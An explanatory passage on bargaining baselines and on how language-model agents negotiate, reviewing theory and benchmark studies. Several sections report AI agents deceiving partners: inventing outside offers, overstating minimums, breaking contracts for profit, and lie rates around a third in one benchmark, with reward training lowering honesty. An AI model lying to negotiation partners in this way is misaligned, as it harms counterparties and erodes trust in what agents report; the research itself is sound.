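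The researchers' agents could agree on contracts that limited their next moves. To judge a contract, an agent simulated the coming turn with and without it, and used a trained network to estimate each player's prospects afterwards. The players' estimated prospects without the contract were the baseline, and the agents looked for contracts that gave a high product of the players' gains over it. These agents beat agents that couldn't negotiate.

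They did worse against agents that agreed to a contract and then broke it when they could profit. Kramár and colleagues tried two defences. In one, an agent stopped negotiating with a partner that had broken a contract. In the other, it also acted to reduce that partner's chances in the game. These defences greatly reduced the advantage of breaking contracts and led to mostly honest communication.

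A simulated baseline is only as accurate as its assumptions about how the agents behave. Suppose A simulates the open pool and assumes that each agent grabs 90 percent of the time and otherwise keeps its quota. The average payoffs are $16.80 for A and $21.90 for B. An equal split of the surplus then gives B $62.55, slightly less than the $65 it would get if the simulation assumed that both agents always grab. If A instead assumed that only A would grab, it would offer B $20, which is no more than B could get if both grabbed.

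### Building a bargaining solution into the software

Some recent designs aim directly at a bargaining solution instead of leaving the division to the agents' concessions. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* uses a *diffusion model*, which starts from random numbers and removes the noise step by step until it has a pair of payoffs. Because a model trained on human negotiations would reproduce people's inefficient deals, a correction during the last steps moves the payoffs towards a higher product of gains and away from any result that gives an agent less than its disagreement payoff.

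The researchers tested the system on artificial problems and on two collections of human negotiations. In CaSiNo, people divide camping supplies, and in Deal or No Deal, they divide books, hats and balls. The table gives the average product of gains as a percentage of the product under the Nash solution.

| Data | Without the correction | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial problems | 24.3% | 99.5% |
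| CaSiNo | 5.6% | 54.2% |
| Deal or No Deal | 67.5% | 88.7% |

With the correction, every result gave both sides at least their disagreement payoff. This was also true of the human data without the correction, so the human data were an easy test. The system proposes payoffs rather than a division of the items, and it treats the possible payoffs as if they filled a quarter circle. Someone still has to find a division that produces the proposed payoffs, if one exists.

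The correction also requires each side's true disagreement payoff and priorities. If A's fallback is $20 but A reports $50, a system that finds the exact Nash solution will give A 7.5 hours instead of six. It will also guarantee A at least $50, although A would have accepted much less.

Developers can also put rules into the channel through which agents communicate. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents from different developers exchange tasks and messages, and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, point out that neither standard ensures that a deal is efficient or leaves both sides better off than no deal. They built a checker that sits between two agents and returns any message that breaks the negotiation protocol. For example, it checks that the agents take turns in order,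 that the proposed shares don't exceed the whole, and that nobody has moved the deadline.

In tests with two Llama models, the checker made results more consistent but had little effect on average efficiency. It also can't check whether a deal is better than no deal. Albayaydh and Zhao define that condition in their theory, but offers in their message format have no field for the no-deal payoff. An offer that leaves B with one hour, worth $5, would pass every check even though B could get $10 elsewhere.

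Adding such a field would let the checker compare an offer with B's reported fallback, but not with the true one. The format for sealed-bid auctions has a similar limit. Each bidder commits to its bid with a hash, so it can't change the bid later, but the bid may have been false from the start.

### Why agents overstate their baselines

With side payments and a baseline of (20, 10), A and B get (65, 55). If A claims that its fallback is worth $80, the same formula gives (95, 25), and B still accepts because it gets more than $10. If B also exaggerates, claiming $50, the two claims add up to $130, which is more than the $120 available. The software then finds no possible deal, and A and B get only their real fallbacks of $20 and $10.

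A better formula can't fully solve this problem. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied a buyer and a seller who each know only how much an item is worth to themselves. The two values are independent, and their possible ranges overlap, so neither side can be sure that a trade is worthwhile. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no procedure can then meet all of these conditions:

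- The item changes hands whenever it is worth more to the buyer.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- Nobody else has to put money in.

The result covers every procedure, including those in which agents don't submit reports, because one can redesign any procedure so that the agents report honestly and the software exaggerates for them.

Suppose each agent owns six of the twelve hours, and A may buy B's. B's hours are worth $60 to A and $30 to B, but each agent knows only that the other's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. A names a bid and B names an asking price, and if the bid is at least as high, they trade at the price halfway between the two. In a well-known equilibrium of this game, A bids two thirds of its value plus $8.33, and B asks for two thirds of its value plus $25. Here A bids $48.33, B asks for $45, and they trade at $46.67.

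If the hours were worth $40 to B, it would ask for $51.67 and the agents would not trade, although trading would add $20 to the total. In this equilibrium, the agents trade only if the hours are worth at least $25 more to A than to B. On average, they obtain about 84 percent of the possible gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that for evenly spread values like these, no procedure that meets the other two conditions can do better.

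An outside subsidy can remove the incentive to lie. Suppose A pays whatever B reports as its value, and B receives whatever A reports. Neither agent's report then affects its own price, so both do best to tell the truth. But A pays $30 and B receives $60, so an outsider has to contribute the other $30, which equals the entire gain from the trade.

The theorem also doesn't apply if both agents know that a trade is worthwhile. If the hours are always worth more than $50 to A and less than $50 to B, a fixed price of $50 works every time. Evidence can help by narrowing the range of possible values. For example, a signed quote from the rental company can prove how much computing time A could rent and at what price, although A's owner may still be the only one who knows what that time would earn.

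## How language-model agents bargain in tests

Researchers who test language-model agents avoid the problem of private values by assigning the payoffs themselves. They tell each agent what a deal is worth to it and what it gets without one, so they can calculate afterwards how well it did. But to turn the result into a score, they have to choose a baseline too.

The table shows how the same outcomes in the pool would score against three baselines. Each entry gives A's and B's gains as percentages of the largest surplus available over the baseline used.

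| Outcome (A, B) | Pool closes, (20, 10) | Equal quotas, (60, 30) | Mutual grabbing, (10, 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (65, 55) | 50 and 50 | 17 and 83 | 61 and 39 |
| (75, 45) | 61 and 39 | 50 and 50 | 72 and 28 |
| (55, 65) | 39 and 61 | A loses $5 | 50 and 50 |
| Six hours each, no payment, (60, 30) | 44 and 22 | 0 and 0 | 56 and 11 |

The deal (55, 65) is an even split by one score and a loss for A by another. The tests in this section all measure an agent's gains relative to what it would have without a deal. None gives an agent a fair entitlement that differs from that fallback, so they can't show how an agent would treat the quotas.

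### Deals that are worse than no deal

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in a simulated supply chain. A seller that makes goods for $30 a unit negotiates with a buyer that resells them for $60. They have ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. Both sides earn nothing without a deal, so a contract with a negative expected profit is worse than no deal, and the prompts told the agents to reject such contracts.

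In the main experiment, each model played both sides of 240 negotiations. The three flagship models never accepted a losing contract. For the mid-tier models, at least one side accepted one in 0.6 percent of negotiations. For the three weakest models, the rate was 19.2 percent. It was 36.2 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 20 percent for Qwen2.5-14B, but only 2.9 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B were the only models in the study that don't reason before they answer. They were also the oldest, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of age.

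Buyers made this mistake more often than sellers (5.1 percent compared with 1.4 percent), probably because their calculation is harder. A seller only has to compare the payment with its production cost, but a buyer has to estimate how much it will sell. If units resell for $60 each and demand averages 40 units, a buyer that orders 60 will take in about $2,400. It loses about $300 if it pays $2,700 for them, even though $45 a unit looks like a good price.

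The arithmetic is much easier in TERMS-Bench, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*. An agent haggles over a single price with a simulated partner, and the prompt contains the agent's reservation value. Each of 13 models played 1,800 negotiations. In a third of these, the seller's minimum was above the buyer's maximum, so the right result was no deal. Twelve models never made a deal in these cases, and Qwen3.6-Plus made about one, a rate of 0.17 percent.

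GPT-4o-mini was among the twelve, even though it had the worst record in the supply chain. It seems able to stay within a limit stated in the prompt, but often unable to calculate one. Its clean record in TERMS-Bench may also reflect a general tendency not to agree, since it closed only 52 percent of the deals that would have benefited both sides.

Some models broke the rules without ending up in a bad deal. Serious violations, which include offers beyond the agent's own limit, occurred in 2.1 percent of Qwen3.6-Plus's negotiations, 1.5 percent of Grok 4.20's and 1.3 percent of GLM-5.1's. Against a real partner, a single offer beyond its limit could lose the agent money.

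A benchmark can also make models look more reliable by leaving out those that fail. For PieArena, Zhu and colleagues started with 326 models and kept 13. To qualify, a model had to walk away reliably when no worthwhile deal existed and, in another case, reach a verified deal worth at least its BATNA.

Liang and Xu recommend that ordinary software check a contract's profit before a weaker model can accept it. The check needs the agent's no-deal payoff, but it can run on the owner's side, so the owner doesn't have to reveal that payoff to the other agent.

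### Efficient deals and even splits

Changing the price only moves money from one side to the other, but other terms can increase the total gain, as when A takes all twelve hours and pays B. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents find such terms. Its benchmark, AgenticPay, has 160 tasks in online shopping, food delivery, ride-hailing and apartment rental. The agents negotiate price together with terms such as delivery time or lease length, without knowing how much the other side cares about each. A side's gain is zero if the contract is worth exactly its reservation value, and also if there is no deal.

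Of Claude Sonnet 4.6's agreements, 21.2 percent were on or close to the Pareto frontier, compared with 14.5 percent of GPT-5.4's. Only 8.5 percent of Claude's agreements and 8.1 percent of GPT-5.4's were also reasonably even, and none of the five models tested exceeded 8.9 percent. The standard for "even" was generous, since it required the product of the two shares to be at least 0.2, which allows a split of 72 to 28 on the frontier. The pool deal (75, 45) would just pass this test if the baseline were mutual grabbing, while (65, 55) would fail it if the baseline were the quotas.

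On average, the agreements captured between 57 and 67 percent of the largest possible surplus, depending on the model. Bad terms explain only part of this gap. Three quarters of the tasks involve several buyers or sellers, and in those tasks the maximum is the surplus that the best possible pair could reach. An agent that picks the wrong partner can therefore fall short even if it negotiates perfect terms.

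AgenticPay's main score combines efficiency and evenness. If *r*<sub>b</sub> and *r*<sub>s</sub> are the buyer's and seller's shares of the largest possible surplus, a valid deal in round *t* scores

0.99<sup>*t*−1</sup> × (20 + 320 *r*<sub>b</sub> *r*<sub>s</sub>).

An even split of the whole surplus in the first round scores 100. A split of 72 to 28 still scores 84.5, but an even split of two thirds of the surplus scores only 55.6, so waste lowers the score much more than moderate unevenness does. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average, 42.3, followed by GPT-5.4 with 35.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 34.8. Claude reached the frontier most often, but its agreements were frequently lopsided and 7.5 percent of its negotiations ran out of time.

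The models look far more efficient in the supply chain, where they captured 95.4 percent of the possible surplus. That task is easier because quantity is the only term that affects the total and the prompts contain the formulas for both sides' profits. The 95.4 percent figure also ignores delay. The agents took about three rounds to agree, while the theoretical benchmark takes 1.25 on average. If each side's profit shrinks with every round at the rate given in the prompt, the models kept only 66 percent of the surplus, compared with 96 percent for the benchmark. With this discounting, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max fell from 98.7 percent to 50.8 percent, the lowest of the nine models. Programs exchange offers within seconds, so Liang and Xu treat the discounted figure as a stress test rather than a forecast of real losses.

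Whether the supply-chain agents divided the surplus well depends on the standard. When a one-round delay cut a payoff to 40 percent of its value for the buyer and 90 percent for the seller, the buyer's benchmark share of the surplus was about 13 percent, but buyers got 40 percent. With the discount factors reversed, the benchmark share was 91 percent, and buyers got 71 percent. The models made less use of an advantage in patience than rational bargainers would. An arbitrator who favours even splits might prefer the models' deals.

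TERMS-Bench rewards an agent for taking as much as it can. Its main score is the agent's share of the surplus, or zero if the negotiation fails, so an agent that always split evenly would score 0.5. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 0.694. GPT-5.4 ranked eleventh out of 13 with 0.531, although its average was much closer to an even split than Claude's. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.189, well below the 0.387 scored by a simple program that concedes 30 percent of the remaining distance to its limit each time.

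Even splits between two copies of one model are weak evidence of how it will do against others. In the supply chain test, Gemini 3 Pro gave the buyer 54 percent of the surplus when it played both sides. Against the flagship models of OpenAI and Alibaba, it took 67 percent on average as the buyer and 48 percent as the seller. It tends to open with demands for 82 to 92 percent of the surplus, which cancel out when both sides make them. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27 percent on average when it sold to the other two. An owner who wants a fair deal therefore has to consider which model is on the other side.

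### Invented alternatives and hidden limits

In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), Shah, Agarwal and colleagues had four small OpenAI models negotiate the sale of a house. Each model played both sides in 100 negotiations. The seller would accept as little as $225,000 and the buyer would pay up to $235,000, so an even split gives a price of $230,000. If the seller invents another offer of $232,000 and the buyer believes it, an even split of the remaining difference gives $233,500.

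Shah and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to label the tactics in each turn. According to these labels, o4-mini invented an alternative 7 percent of the time and GPT-4.1-nano 5 percent, compared with 3 percent for people who had negotiated over the same house in an earlier experiment. These differences are small, and the labels matched those of human reviewers only moderately well. Many sellers revealed their true minimum early, against their instructions. The median price was $230,000 for people and $225,000 for GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, at which the buyer gets the entire surplus.

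In a second experiment, the prompts gave one or both sides strong or weak alternatives, together with low or high time pressure. The table shows median prices in thousands of dollars for negotiations in which the agents also had details of the house and its neighbourhood.

| Model | Strong seller | Weak seller | Strong buyer | Weak buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 232.5 | 232.5 | 230.0 | 233.8 |
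| GPT-4.1-nano | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 |
| o4-mini | 226.3 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 233.8 |

Shah and colleagues conclude that the models ignore leverage. Whether that is a mistake depends partly on the baseline, because the prompts changed the story but left the limits at $225,000 and $235,000. Under the outside-option principle, an alternative affects the price only if someone would take it, so an agent could be right to ignore it. Time pressure should still matter, since the less patient side does worse in Rubinstein's model. Neither idea explains why o4-mini sold for $8,700 more when the seller was desperate than when buyers were queuing up. The wording may also have affected the results, since the buyer's prompt in these scenarios gave $225,000 as the target price and many of the negotiations ended at exactly that price.

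Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) tested newer models in *Used Car Salesbots?* and varied what each side knew about the other's limit. The agents traded cheap goods such as rice and soap. In each of up to six rounds, both sides named a price and sent a message, and they traded at the midpoint of the two prices once the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's. Both sides got zero if they made no deal, so the natural reference was again the price halfway between their limits. Each model played against itself 320 times, 80 for each column of the table. The table shows the buyer's percentage of the surplus.

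| Model | Both know both limits | Only the seller knows both | Only the buyer knows both | Each knows only its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52 | 70 | 32 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56 | 69 | 35 | 52 |
| GPT-5.2 | 53 | 66 | 37 | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50 | 59 | 33 | 44 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56 | 58 | 35 | 40 |

When both sides knew both limits, the splits were close to even. When only one side knew them, that side did worse. For example, if an informed seller's limit is $1 and the buyer's is $2, a buyer's share of 70 percent means a price of $1.30, although the seller knows that the buyer could pay $2. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the informed side gave in to ambitious demands from its uninformed partner. They contrast this with theories in which the informed side captures most of the surplus. Those theories assume different procedures, such as take-it-or-leave-it offers,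 so the result is better evidence that the models use information badly than that they depart from the equilibrium of this game.

The informed agents did try to exploit what they knew. GPT-5.2 rated their honesty on a scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (full openness even against their own interest), where 1 means misleading but technically true and 2 means withholding information without lying. Their scores averaged between 1.01 and 1.26. In one negotiation where neither side knew the other's limit, a seller run by Claude Opus 4.7 claimed a minimum about $1 above its real one. The uninformed agents were slightly too trusting, with average credulity scores between 2.25 and 2.69 on a similar scale where 2 is neutral. GPT-5.2 was also one of the models tested, so a judge from another company would have been a useful check.

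Misleading the other side brought these agents little, but training can change that. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with rewards for its own share of the surplus but not for deception as such. When they trained only the buyer, its share rose by at least 34 percentage points in the setting it had trained for, and its honesty score fell by about 0.35. With one of two training methods, a trained seller pushed the average price above the untrained buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money. When they trained one model for both roles, the results favoured the seller, and failed negotiations reduced the total by up to 14 percent of the surplus.

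In PieArena, an automated judge also found frequent lies. Zhu and colleagues report lie rates of about 40 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, 34 percent for GPT-5.2 and 32 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while xAI's models stayed roughly in the single digits or low teens. The negotiators had private BATNAs as well as private preferences, so they had more to lie about than in a simple sale.

Agents can also lose money by reacting to true signals. In TERMS-Bench, the simulated partner's messages sometimes contained useful hints about whether it was conciliatory or aggressive. All 13 models earned less with the hints, by between 0.9 and 6.3 percent of the surplus, although the difference was statistically clear for only nine. Friendly messages led them to concede too much. In a version with real products and their usual Amazon prices, the loss from hints shrank for all eleven models that Zhang and colleagues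 tested. A public reference price may give an agent a more reliable basis for bargaining than the other side's tone.

### Comparisons with people

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had people and programs play the same trading game. Three players start with ten chips of each colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, and each player has a private value for every other colour, between 10 cents and $1. The players take turns proposing swaps, and each makes three proposals. A player's gain is the change in value from their starting chips, as in Nash's example of Bill and Jack. Qian and colleagues compared the players' total gain with the highest total that leaves nobody worse off than at the start.

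The 216 human participants played in groups of three for real money. With three colours, they reached 59 percent of the maximum, and groups of GPT-4o agents reached 62 percent. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 42 to 45 percent across versions with two to four colours. *Bayesian agents* reached 74 to 80 percent. These are programs written for this game that update their estimates of the other players' values after every trade or refusal.

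People and GPT-4o got similar results in different ways. People tended to ask for about as many chips as they offered. GPT-4o often offered more chips than it asked for, sometimes five for one, and some of its proposals would have left it worse off. The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they offered, and the other players often refused their proposals.

Qian and colleagues describe the people's offers as consistent with fairness norms, but this fairness is measured in chips, and equal numbers of chips, like equal numbers of hours, can bring very unequal gains. Suppose a green chip is worth 50 cents to both players, and a blue chip is worth 20 cents to the first and 90 cents to the second. If the first player trades a blue chip for the second player's green chip, the first gains 30 cents and the second gains 40. If the blue chip were worth 45 cents to the first player, the same trade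 would bring that player only 5 cents, while the second would still gain 40.

Each group contained only one kind of player. GPT-4o's generosity did little harm to the group because its partners were generous too, but a Bayesian agent might have taken advantage of it. Both language models date from May 2024. Qian and colleagues also tried Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, but these couldn't reliably propose valid trades.

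PieArena includes negotiations between people and a model. Zhu and colleagues recruited business students at the end of a negotiation course and recorded 167 sessions. In 23 of them, two students negotiated a job offer with several terms. These pairs achieved an average of 87 percent of the largest possible surplus over their BATNAs. In the same case, pairs of GPT-5 agents achieved 96 percent, pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 agents 80 percent, and pairs of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents 75 percent.

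In the other sessions, students faced a GPT-5 agent in a property sale or a job negotiation. The agent claimed at least as large a share of the surplus as the students did, even in the job negotiation, for which the students had received extra training. In the property sale, the student was always the seller, so the result may partly reflect an advantage for buyers. Still, these students are a more demanding comparison than untrained volunteers. Shah and colleagues, who tested only small models, held that better models don't negotiate better, and this finding counts against that view.

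### What the owner tells the agent

In most of these tests, every agent got the same kind of prompt. In real use, an agent's owner can choose the prompt, and that choice can matter more than the model. In the supply-chain test, the experimental design explained only 15 percent of the variation in the buyer's share. The patience that the prompts assigned to each side accounted for 90 percent of that explained variation.

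Liang and Xu conclude that a firm can set how patient its agent is. B's owner might tell B that it loses nothing by waiting, even if the owner is in a hurry. But in the experiment, the prompts told both agents how patient each side was. Outside the experiment, B's owner would still have to convince A that B is patient, which is the same problem as convincing A that B has a good outside option.

The form of communication also shifts the split. When Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers, the buyer's share in negotiations between two GPT-5-mini agents rose from 42 to 51 percent. Zhu and colleagues added software that had the agent track what the other side seemed to want and plan its next move. This raised Claude Opus 4.5 from 80 to 90 percent of the possible surplus in the job negotiation, enough to overtake the students' average, but GPT-5 gained only one point.

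Liang and Xu describe a competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues in which 286 people wrote prompts for agents that then conducted 182,812 negotiations. Vaccaro and colleagues identified the choice of prompt strategy as a central influence on the results. Qian and colleagues mention a marketplace experiment by Imas and colleagues in which agents with prompts written by different people reached more varied deals than people who negotiated for themselves. Agents that run on the same model may therefore aim for different deals if different people wrote their prompts.

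In Project Deal, which Liang and Xu also describe, Anthropic employees let Claude agents trade their real belongings without approving each step. The more capable agents sold at higher prices and bought at lower ones. Liang and Xu found the same pattern among OpenAI's models, where GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5-mini as both buyer and seller. The pattern did not hold across companies, since Qwen3-Max is a capable model but did badly as a seller. Project Deal is closer to ordinary use than a game with assigned payoffs, but it is harder to score for fairness, because only the owners know what their belongings are worth to them, and they may not have thought of a number before the agent asked.

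The other tests leave out much of what makes a baseline matter in a long relationship. Their negotiations last at most 20 rounds, and the agents usually meet once, so they don't build reputations or return to renegotiate. An agent that bluffs about its alternatives in a single sale faces no consequences later. But A and B share the pool every day, so if A kept mentioning another offer that didn't exist, B would eventually find out.
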